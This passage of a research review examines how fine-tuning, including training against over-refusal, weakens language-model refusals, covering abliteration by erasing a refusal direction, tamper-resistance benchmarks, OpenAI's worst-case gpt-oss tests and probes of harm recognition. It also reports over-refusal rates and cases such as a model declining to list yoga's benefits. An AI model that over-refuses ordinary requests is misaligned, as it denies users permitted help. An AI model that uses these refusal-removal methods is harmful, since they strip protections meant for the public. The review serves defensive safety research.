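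The gradient of the preference loss shows when this should happen. Let $m_x$ be the margin by which training has favoured refusal over answering on a harmless request $x$, defined as in the section on swapped labels, and $m_{x'}$ the same margin on a harmful request $x'$. One small step of plain gradient descent on the harmless pair changes the margin on the harmful request by about

$$\Delta m_{x'} \approx -\eta\,\sigma(m_x)\,\nabla_\theta m_x\cdot\nabla_\theta m_{x'}$$

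where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model also becomes less inclined to refuse the harmful request. If they are at right angles, the harmful request is unaffected.

Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity between 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones that sound harmful. The similarity stayed high throughout safety training, so a model that starts refusing fewer requests of one kind might also refuse fewer of the other.

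*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on pairs meant to reduce over-refusal. The model's refusal rate on harmless test requests fell from 8.80% to 0.40%, while the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 11.33% to 87.33%.

Zhang and colleagues used DPO with compliant answers to harmful requests and raised attack success on the same model by only 6 points. They used different data, settings and tests, so the two effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, DPO can evidently affect this model more than their result suggests.

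### When the change carries over to harmful requests

Training a model to answer harmless requests doesn't always weaken its refusals of harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied when it does. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their data had no rejected responses. Each example paired a harmless request with an ordinary, harmless answer, and the requests varied in how inclined the model was to refuse them. They call it safety offset learning when a model learns from such examples to suppress its tendency to refuse, and then does so on harmful requests too.

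Two conditions had to hold together. The training had to demand a large change, meaning that the model refused many of the training requests beforehand. There also had to be no shortcut, such as a surface feature shared by the training requests. With a shortcut, the model can learn to answer requests that have this feature while treating all others as before. Three of the nine versions that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B show the pattern:

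| Training requests refused beforehand | Shortcut available | Attack success on AdvBench afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Yes | 5% |
| 91% | No | 69% |
| 33% | No | 11% |

Across all nine versions, the initial refusal rate was almost unrelated to later attack success (rank correlation 0.10). Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, but the 64-point difference between the first two rows is far larger than the variation between seeds that Young found with weight edits.

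These rates come from phrase matching, which can overstate harmful compliance. In one later run, attack success reached 94%, but a judge that graded harm from 1 to 5 gave an average of only 2.47. Evidently, many answers contained no refusal but were not very harmful. Wang and colleagues used this judge in their main experiment, which compared five training sets. The table gives the average grade on AdvBench for three of them.

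| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data chosen for refusal | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Harmless examples that the model was inclined to refuse did much more damage than ordinary ones, but much less than harmful answers. A safety classifier found no harmful content in these examples, so overlooked harmful material is unlikely to be the cause. Ordinary harmless data had almost no effect here, whereas Qi and colleagues found a clear effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and scoring, so a researcher can't measure the effect of harmless fine-tuning in one experiment and subtract it from the results of another.

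In another test, Wang and colleagues varied only how likely the training requests were to be refused. They made four versions of the same 100 requests and kept the answers identical. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its average harm grades were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, up from 1.01 before training. This is good evidence for the first condition, although it too comes from a single run per version.

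The mechanism is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that the weight changes from their harmless data were slightly more similar to those from harmful data than the changes from ordinary harmless data were. On one set of harmful examples, the similarity was 0.14 for their data and 0.11 for ordinary data, where 1 means the same direction. The difference was larger among the 5% of weights where the two harmless datasets had the most different effects, but selecting weights this way makes a difference easier to find. Wang and colleagues also have no way to tell in advance whether a given dataset offers a shortcut.

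Training against over-refusal tends to meet the first condition because it targets requests that the model wrongly refuses. It may also meet the second if those requests are varied. However, Wang and colleagues did not test preference pairs, and penalising refusals could make the change carry over to harmful requests more easily than SFT does.

### Reducing over-refusal while keeping refusals

Several teams have reduced over-refusal without losing much safety, mostly by training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. Lu and colleagues add a training stage before the usual SFT on refusals. It makes the model's internal states for harmful requests more similar to one another and different from its states for harmless requests that sound harmful. The table compares models with and without this stage, using over-refusal on 1,319 harmless requests from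 OR-Bench and attack success on 938 harmful requests. The paper reports the opposite measures, the share of requests answered and the share of answers judged safe, and both rates in the table are calculated from these.

| Model | Over-refusal, usual training | Over-refusal, with extra stage | Attack success, usual training | Attack success, with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
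| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 29% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 7% | 9% |

Over-refusal fell in all three models, and attack success rose by at most two points. The extra stage reduced general ability somewhat, mainly in Llama 3 8B, whose score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

Lu and colleagues also added harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with answers, to the safety training data. This cut Qwen2.5 7B's over-refusal on OR-Bench from 66% to 47% without changing attack success, but it didn't reduce Llama 3 8B's over-refusal. A model can therefore learn to answer such requests without becoming worse at refusing harmful ones.

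Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, separate the training updates as well as the internal states. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, they found that the updates from refusing harmful requests lie mostly along a few shared directions. Their method identifies these directions and removes them from the updates that teach the model to answer harmless requests. If $g$ is such an update's gradient and $P$ projects onto the shared directions, training uses

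$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

so the two kinds of training interfere less. The refusal updates stay as they are, because weakening them could make the model less safe. Compared with the next-best method on each measure, this one improved over-refusal scores by up to 14.03% and safety scores by up to 1.20%, both in relative terms.

Other experiments show the loss of safety more clearly. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained two models to refuse harmful requests after other developers had altered them to refuse less. They mixed the harmful requests with either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. With the ordinary instructions, the altered Llama 3 refused more than half of the requests in each of five harmless test sets, including 96% of school mathematics problems. With the matched requests, it refused 1%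 of those problems, and its over-refusal on a difficult part of OR-Bench fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, but attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The altered Qwen2.5 showed a similar trade-off. Even with the matched requests, both models refused many more harmless requests than before the training.

The trade-off also appears without fine-tuning, in experiments that *OPIUM* (2026) describes with steering, which adds a fixed signal to a model's internal states as it runs. A signal for refusal cut Qwen2.5 7B's attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered fully from 56.3% to 38.4%. An adjusted signal raised that share to 61.3%, but attack success rose again to 27.5%, which reversed nearly three quarters of the safety gain.

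*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models answer more harmless requests that sound harmful when the refusals in their safety training give only reasons, without a stock statement of refusal. Unlike a stock statement, a reason has to refer to what is wrong with the particular request, which may help the model learn to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful.

The fine-tuning methods that kept attack success low all trained on safe responses to harmful requests alongside the harmless examples. Data that only reward answering contain no such responses. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, adding safe examples also limited the damage from training on harmful ones. But none of these teams trained the same model on the same harmless pairs with and without added refusals of harmful requests. That comparison would show how much of the protection comes from the refusals and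 how much from the more elaborate methods.

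## Testing refusals and general ability together

A model helps with a harmful request only if it answers and the answer is good enough to use. Fine-tuning can change both at once. Most of the experiments described so far measured refusals and ability on separate tests, often after a single training run per method. Two published software tools, the safety gap toolkit and TamperBench, now test both on many models in a standard way.

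### Three changes behind one score

Suppose a researcher scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness and gives each refusal a 0. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. Let $a_0$ be the average usefulness of the original model's answers, including those it would give if it didn't refuse. Fine-tuning may destroy some ability, $L$, and add some, $G$, so the new model's answers average $a_0-L+G$. The overall score then changes by

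$$(1-r_1)(a_0-L+G)-(1-r_0)\,a_0=(r_0-r_1)\,a_0+(1-r_1)(G-L)$$

The first term on the right is ability that the refusals had hidden. The second is the net effect of the training on ability.

In an invented example, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 10%, $a_0$ is 0.6, and training destroys 0.2 of ability and adds 0.05. The overall score rises from 0.06 to 0.405. Ability that refusals had hidden adds 0.48 to the score, and the net loss of ability from training subtracts 0.135. The model's answers become a quarter less useful, although the two overall scores alone would suggest that training made it far more capable.

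Researchers cannot measure $a_0$ directly because the original model refuses to answer, so they have to estimate it from harmless questions on related subjects or from a version of the model that no longer refuses.

### Compliance multiplied by knowledge

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the first approach and multiplies two measurements. One is the share of questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged with StrongREJECT. The other is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to such attacks. The safety gap is how much this product rises when the model's refusals are removed.

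The toolkit scores knowledge by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token and taking the most probable letter as the model's answer. It ignores what the model writes, so a model that would have refused still gets a score.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples, and direct weight edits. They did not use preference pairs. Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, and the altered versions answered up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it.

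The product of compliance and accuracy stayed below 0.05 for most of the released models, whatever their size, but grew with size in the altered ones. At 95% compliance, an accuracy of 55% gives a product of 0.52 and an accuracy of 85% gives 0.81. A developer who tested only the released models would not see this increase.

In a third test, Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model grade the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. After SFT, the grades were typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original model's, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct weight edits hardly changed the grades. Neither the multiple-choice scores nor the product reflected the damage from SFT.

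Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overestimates danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The product is also misleadingly high for models that guess. Guessing on WMDP gives 25% accuracy, so a model that answered every request and knew nothing would score 0.25, five times the score of most of the original models.

### Searching under a limit on lost ability

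A single training run is weak evidence about how well a model resists fine-tuning. The run's settings may have been too weak to change the model or strong enough to ruin its general ability, as may have happened with Yi and colleagues' two Llama 2 models.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by searching over training settings. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, the software makes 40 attempts, using earlier results to choose the next settings. After each attempt, it scores the model's answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT and tests general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. It then discards every attempt in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score and reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

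A rough calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. If a share $p$ of the possible settings would work and a researcher picks $n$ of them at random, the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a $p=5\%$ chance of success, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, while 40 attempts all fail only 13% of the time. With $p=1\%$, 40 attempts all fail 67% of the time. A guided search should do better than random picks, but a failed search is still weaker evidence than a successful one.

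A weak test can also make a defence look effective. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened form of fine-tuning. Under this weak form, the defended Qwen3 8B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Under full-strength fine-tuning, the defended model scored at least 0.82.

The limit on lost ability guards against the opposite error. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and kept the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, where guessing would score about 10%. Such a model's answers may sound specific and convincing enough to get a high StrongREJECT score but contain too little correct information to help anyone.

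The main experiment covered 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. Six of the nine methods used SFT on harmful data, two used SFT on harmless text, and one altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights. For every model, at least one method reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches reached 0.88 on a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

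TamperBench shows that SFT can end most refusals in all of these models with a limited drop in MMLU-Pro, but it does not test DPO or ORPO, so it cannot show what paired responses add. The six harmful SFT methods, each tuned separately for each model, had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Tuning DPO and ORPO in a similar way would show how much of the gap between them in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came from using largely default settings.

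The search maximises only the StrongREJECT score and checks the ability limit afterwards, so it can use many attempts on settings that ruin the model. Reporting the best of 40 attempts also favours those that scored well by chance. If 40 equally good attempts differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would on average score about 0.065 above the mean. Noise in the ability scores also makes it uncertain whether a model is within the limit. For a model that gets 45% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points, while the standard error of a score on 560 questions is about 2.1 points. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

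The scores also depend on the version of the judge. A general language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria gave Llama 3 8B an average of 0.85 over the harmful methods, while a smaller model trained on such scores gave it 0.76. Both versions gave similar comparisons between models.

### When a low score reflects lost or missing ability

Small models can look resistant because they write poor answers. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter base model. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

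TAR, one of the published defences for Llama 3 8B, preserved some refusals but greatly reduced general ability. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the defended model still refused 38% of requests on average, while the undefended one refused 10%. But even before this fine-tuning, the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of cases it wrote out an option without giving the letter that the scoring program looked for. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, so the missing letters explained only a small part of the loss.

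After training with CTRL, another defence, Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell to about 8%, which is worse than guessing. The model kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. It did the same when Hossain and colleagues trained it on the same data mixture without CTRL's rewriting. Without this control, the rewriting would have seemed to be the cause.

### Which ability tests detect which damage

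Answering a multiple-choice question takes a single letter, whereas useful help usually takes a long answer in which every step has to be right, so a model's performance on the two can differ. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured three abilities before and after direct weight edits. The table shows the results for one editing tool.

| Model | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
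|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4% → 49.0% | 77.8% → 77.6% | 44.6% → 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% → 59.5% | 83.3% → 83.4% | 48.5% → 48.4% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68.0% → 66.5% | 78.6% → 77.1% | 70.9% → 52.1% |

Yi lost 18.8 points on GSM8K, the mathematics test, and less than 2 on each of the other tests. The standard error of a GSM8K score is about 1.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the loss. Young suggests that the model may use some of the same internal features for refusal and mathematics. But when a second tool edited the same model, its GSM8K score rose 1.5 points, so removing refusals doesn't require this loss.

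Errors also compound over a long calculation. If a problem takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 77% of the problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59%. A 5-point loss per step becomes an 18-point loss in the final score, which a test of single facts would not show. GSM8K's strict scoring may exaggerate the damage, because it counts an answer in an unexpected format as wrong.

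For the broader comparison in TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran several ability tests on 48 combinations of model and method. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of them. Scores on four other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of those 28, depending on the test. The four were IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; MT-Bench, a conversation test; a set of competition mathematics problems; and a set of programming tasks. A large fall in MMLU-Pro scores therefore usually indicates general damage.

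The figures don't show that a model with a stable MMLU-Pro score is undamaged. The search keeps only the attempts in which that score stayed stable, and those are the attempts in which an undetected loss in conversation or programming would matter. To justify the limit, Hossain and colleagues would need to report how often scores on the other tests fell in the remaining 20 combinations.

Three tests were poor substitutes for the rest. Scores on WMDP and a set of simple programming problems fell when MMLU-Pro scores did, but by less, and scores on LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, did not track MMLU-Pro at all. WMDP's weakness matters for the safety gap toolkit, which uses it as the only measure of knowledge in the product it calculates.

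It makes sense to choose tests that detect different kinds of loss. Changes in IFEval and MT-Bench scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, so running both adds little. A knowledge test, a conversation or instruction test, and a test with long calculations or code would cover more. The calculation or code test would have detected the loss in Yi and the loss in Baichuan 2 13B, which lost most of its programming ability under reversed DPO but only 4.5 points on MMLU.

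Some researchers use a measure that takes less computation, the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the first token of an answer to a harmless prompt. This measure can also mislead. In the 2025 experiments, the divergence was 0.25 for Yi and 0.32 for Mistral, but only Yi lost much of its mathematical ability. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young also concludes that a low first-token divergence does not rule out a large loss of ability, and recommends a measure that covers whole answers.

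The timing of the tests can also matter. A model may stop refusing early in fine-tuning and lose ability only later, in which case stopping sooner would have avoided that loss. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it.

### Controls for lost, hidden and added ability

Each of the three quantities in the equation needs its own comparison.

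| Quantity | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Ability lost in training | The original and fine-tuned models on harmless questions with checkable answers, then the same fine-tuning with harmless data |
| Ability hidden by refusals | The original model and a version trained only to stop refusing, or a model whose ability researchers measured before they taught it to refuse |
| Ability added by the training data | A version trained only to stop refusing and one also trained on the subject of the test |

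A comparison run on harmless data shows whether the harmful content caused a drop in general ability. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples lowered the quality of trivia answers by similar amounts, so the damage came from fine-tuning in general and not from learning to comply.

The same run also shows how far refusals fall without any harmful data, but the result depends on which harmless data the researcher picks. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, using three seeds for each dataset. The general instructions in Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. Data for narrow tasks mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points. A researcher who used narrow tasks as the control would therefore attribute more of the drop in refusals to the harmful data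 than one who used general instructions. Harmful compliance also differed between seeds, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so the control needs repeated runs, as the main experiment does.

For paired training, the control could use harmless pairs, each with a good and a poor answer. Training on these would use the same DPO or ORPO loss but, unlike training on the harmless pairs in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, would not penalise refusals.

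Hidden ability is hardest to measure on truly harmful requests, because few people can check the answers and nobody knows what the model could have written. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid both problems by teaching models to refuse harmless questions. They first measured how well Llama 3.1 models answered questions in mathematics and biology, then trained them to refuse those subjects, and finally got round the refusals in various ways. If $a_0$ is the original accuracy and $a_1$ the accuracy on the questions that the model answers at the end, the share of ability lost is

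$$\frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0}$$

Fine-tuning the models to answer again largely preserved their accuracy, but some jailbreaks did not. In a version of the experiment that used a system instruction to produce the refusals, one automated jailbreak reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy in school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%.

This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing the underlying ability. It applies less directly to a developer's safety training, which is broader and may be more closely tied to other behaviour. The fine-tuning that ended the refusals also used correct answers on the same subjects, so it may have added some ability and hidden a loss. Nikolić and colleagues did not test preference pairs.

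The ability that fine-tuning adds can be as basic as answering requests. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses to harmful requests from each of several models. Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model continued the request in nine cases and produced incoherent text in the tenth. After fine-tuning, eight responses contained a reply. Since none of the first ten responses was a refusal, the fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to requests rather than removed a safety behaviour. This is one reason to separate base and chat models when comparing how much attack success rises.

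### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can make the same comparisons before they publish a model's weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the release of these two open-weight models in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach a biological, chemical or cyber capability that OpenAI classes as "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

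*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety-trained model with altered versions of it. One version was trained only to stop refusing. Others were trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars. All the altered versions were trained with reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. The version trained only to stop refusing refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

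Testing the version without refusals separates ability that refusals had hidden from ability that training added. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored about zero because it refused, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. After the biology training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on that set, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing. Browsing complicates the comparison because it can raise a score without adding to the model's knowledge.

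The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so removing refusals could reveal almost no hidden ability. Training on cybersecurity raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. On the harder simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which training on security tasks did little to correct.

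Wallace and colleagues also used refusal removal as a control when testing whether a change to gpt-oss's training data had reduced the model's knowledge. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in that data by about half. The team trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without this cut, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no clear effect.

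OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in any of these fields. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one internal test and lower on the others. It performed about as well as the best open models of the time, or slightly better. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

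Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so their comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. However, they could have underestimated what gpt-oss itself can be made to do, because the training data were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, the tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Even with better testing, a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out in comparisons with existing models. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

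## What a model still recognises after it stops refusing

Researchers examine a model's internal states to find out whether it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones after it stops refusing, because they can't tell this from refusal rates and ability scores. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer takes as its input. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers can check whether harmful and harmless requests produce points in different regions.

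### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this space. They ran 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the internal states for each group and took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference for every layer and for several tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. They then kept the version that controlled refusal best.

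To erase the direction, they removed the part of every internal state $x$ that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

Erasing $r$ from the internal states made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Building the erasure into the weights is a basic form of abliteration, the kind of edit that Young tested.

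A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others, so $r$ could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the model's activations for these exceptions were closer to its activations for other requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last token of the template, just before the answer, they were closer to those for requests that the model had likewise answered or refused. Deleting the template tokens after the request also made models refuse much less, which suggests that refusal forms partly at those tokens.

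The groupings could also mean that the model had misjudged the exceptions, so Zhao and colleagues intervened directly. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, a model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request, changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes a model towards words of refusal even when those words mean the request is safe. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, which means they are almost at right angles.

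### Testing fine-tuned models with an old probe

Cao and colleagues used the same two positions to study what fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data covering general instructions, programming, school mathematics and medical exam questions. This produced 138 versions, 120 with LoRA and 18 by training all the weights. They describe refusal as weakened in the 84 versions where harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, and as kept in the other 54.

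For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe at both positions in every layer. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, with weights chosen so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. They trained the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then kept the weights fixed and tested them on another 288 of each, in the original model and in every fine-tuned version.

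A probe trained on the original model and then frozen tests whether a fine-tuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same form. A probe retrained on each fine-tuned model could also pick up a difference represented in a completely new form. The end of the request is the first point at which the model has processed all of it, and the last template token is where the model computes the first token of its answer. Reading only at the last template token could make a change in the decision to refuse look like a loss of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

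One measure of the probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay near 1 while the two groups move much closer together. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the groups, relative to the spread of scores within them:

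$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score}-\text{mean harmless score}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. Each model's retention is the median over most of the layers in its deeper half.

In an invented example, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so $d'=10$. Fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5.3 and raises both standard deviations to 1.3. This reduces $d'$ to 4.1, so retention is 0.41. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is still 0.998, but a threshold fixed at 5, halfway between the original averages, misses 41% of the harmful requests.

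### What changed before the answer

At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned models, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. These models include a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Where refusal had weakened, the internal states at this point moved by a median of 0.54 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly.

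At the token just before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those that still refused. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. In the weakened models, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Harmful requests could still be ranked apart from harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

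Retention measured before the answer was lower in models whose harmful compliance had risen more. The rank correlation was −0.87 across all the fine-tuned models and between −0.69 and −0.93 among versions of the same model. When retention was measured at the end of the request, the correlation was only 0.16. Retention can't be used as a compliance rate, though, because its level differs between models. Versions of Qwen3 32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

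The pattern also holds for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that weakened models answered had a median position of 0.95 at the end of the request, close to the refused ones. Just before the answer, their median was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the refused ones. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests a fine-tuned version would answer, so these were not simply borderline cases. The position doesn't fully determine the response, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B still declined one request that fell to 0.30.

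The internal change came before most of the change in behaviour. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the internal change causing the change in behaviour, but it could also arise because a probe detects gradual shifts that are still too small to change the answer.

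### Is the change specific to harmfulness?

Any fine-tuning is likely to change the model's activations somewhat just before the answer, because training on answers directly affects the token where the model starts to write them. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues fitted a control probe for whether a request is longer than the median of its group, a property unrelated to harm. The table gives median retention for this probe and several other checks.

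| What was measured | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, probe fitted again | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Harmfulness, similarly worded pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
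| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The length probe also lost much of its separation before the answer, so part of the drop in the harmfulness probe's separation is unrelated to harm. But the harmfulness probe lost more separation than the length probe in versions with weakened refusal, and less in versions that kept refusing. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every version that kept refusing. The same was true of length retention in only two models.

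Refitting the linear probe on the fine-tuned model raised median retention from 0.38 to 0.67. Roughly half of the missing separation was therefore still present but arranged differently, and the refitted probe couldn't recover the rest.

Cao and colleagues also tracked directions that earlier researchers had identified. The refusal direction kept a median of 0.43 of its separation where refusal had weakened and 0.88 elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction kept 1.01 in both groups.

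### What the probe detects

The near-perfect scores at the end of the request overstate how well the probe identifies harm in general. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe could partly rely on differences in style. Matching the requests for length made no difference, but scores fell on requests from new sources. Even in the original models, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 when the probe had to separate new harmful requests from ordinary ones, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests sounded harmful. At its original threshold, the probe flagged only 27 to 51% of the new harmful requests. When refusal weakened, the probe also separated requests from new sources less well at the end of the request, though the drop was much smaller than at the position before the answer.

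Punctuation may also confound these probes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the request in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the request explained where the request fell along that direction. If the harmful requests in a dataset often lack a full stop and the harmless ones have one, a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Fine-tuning doesn't change how a request ends, so such a probe would probably still separate them even if the model had lost its ability to recognise harm. Matching the requests for length doesn't rule this out. Zhao and colleagues' interventions and the similarly worded pairs make punctuation less likely to explain the whole result.

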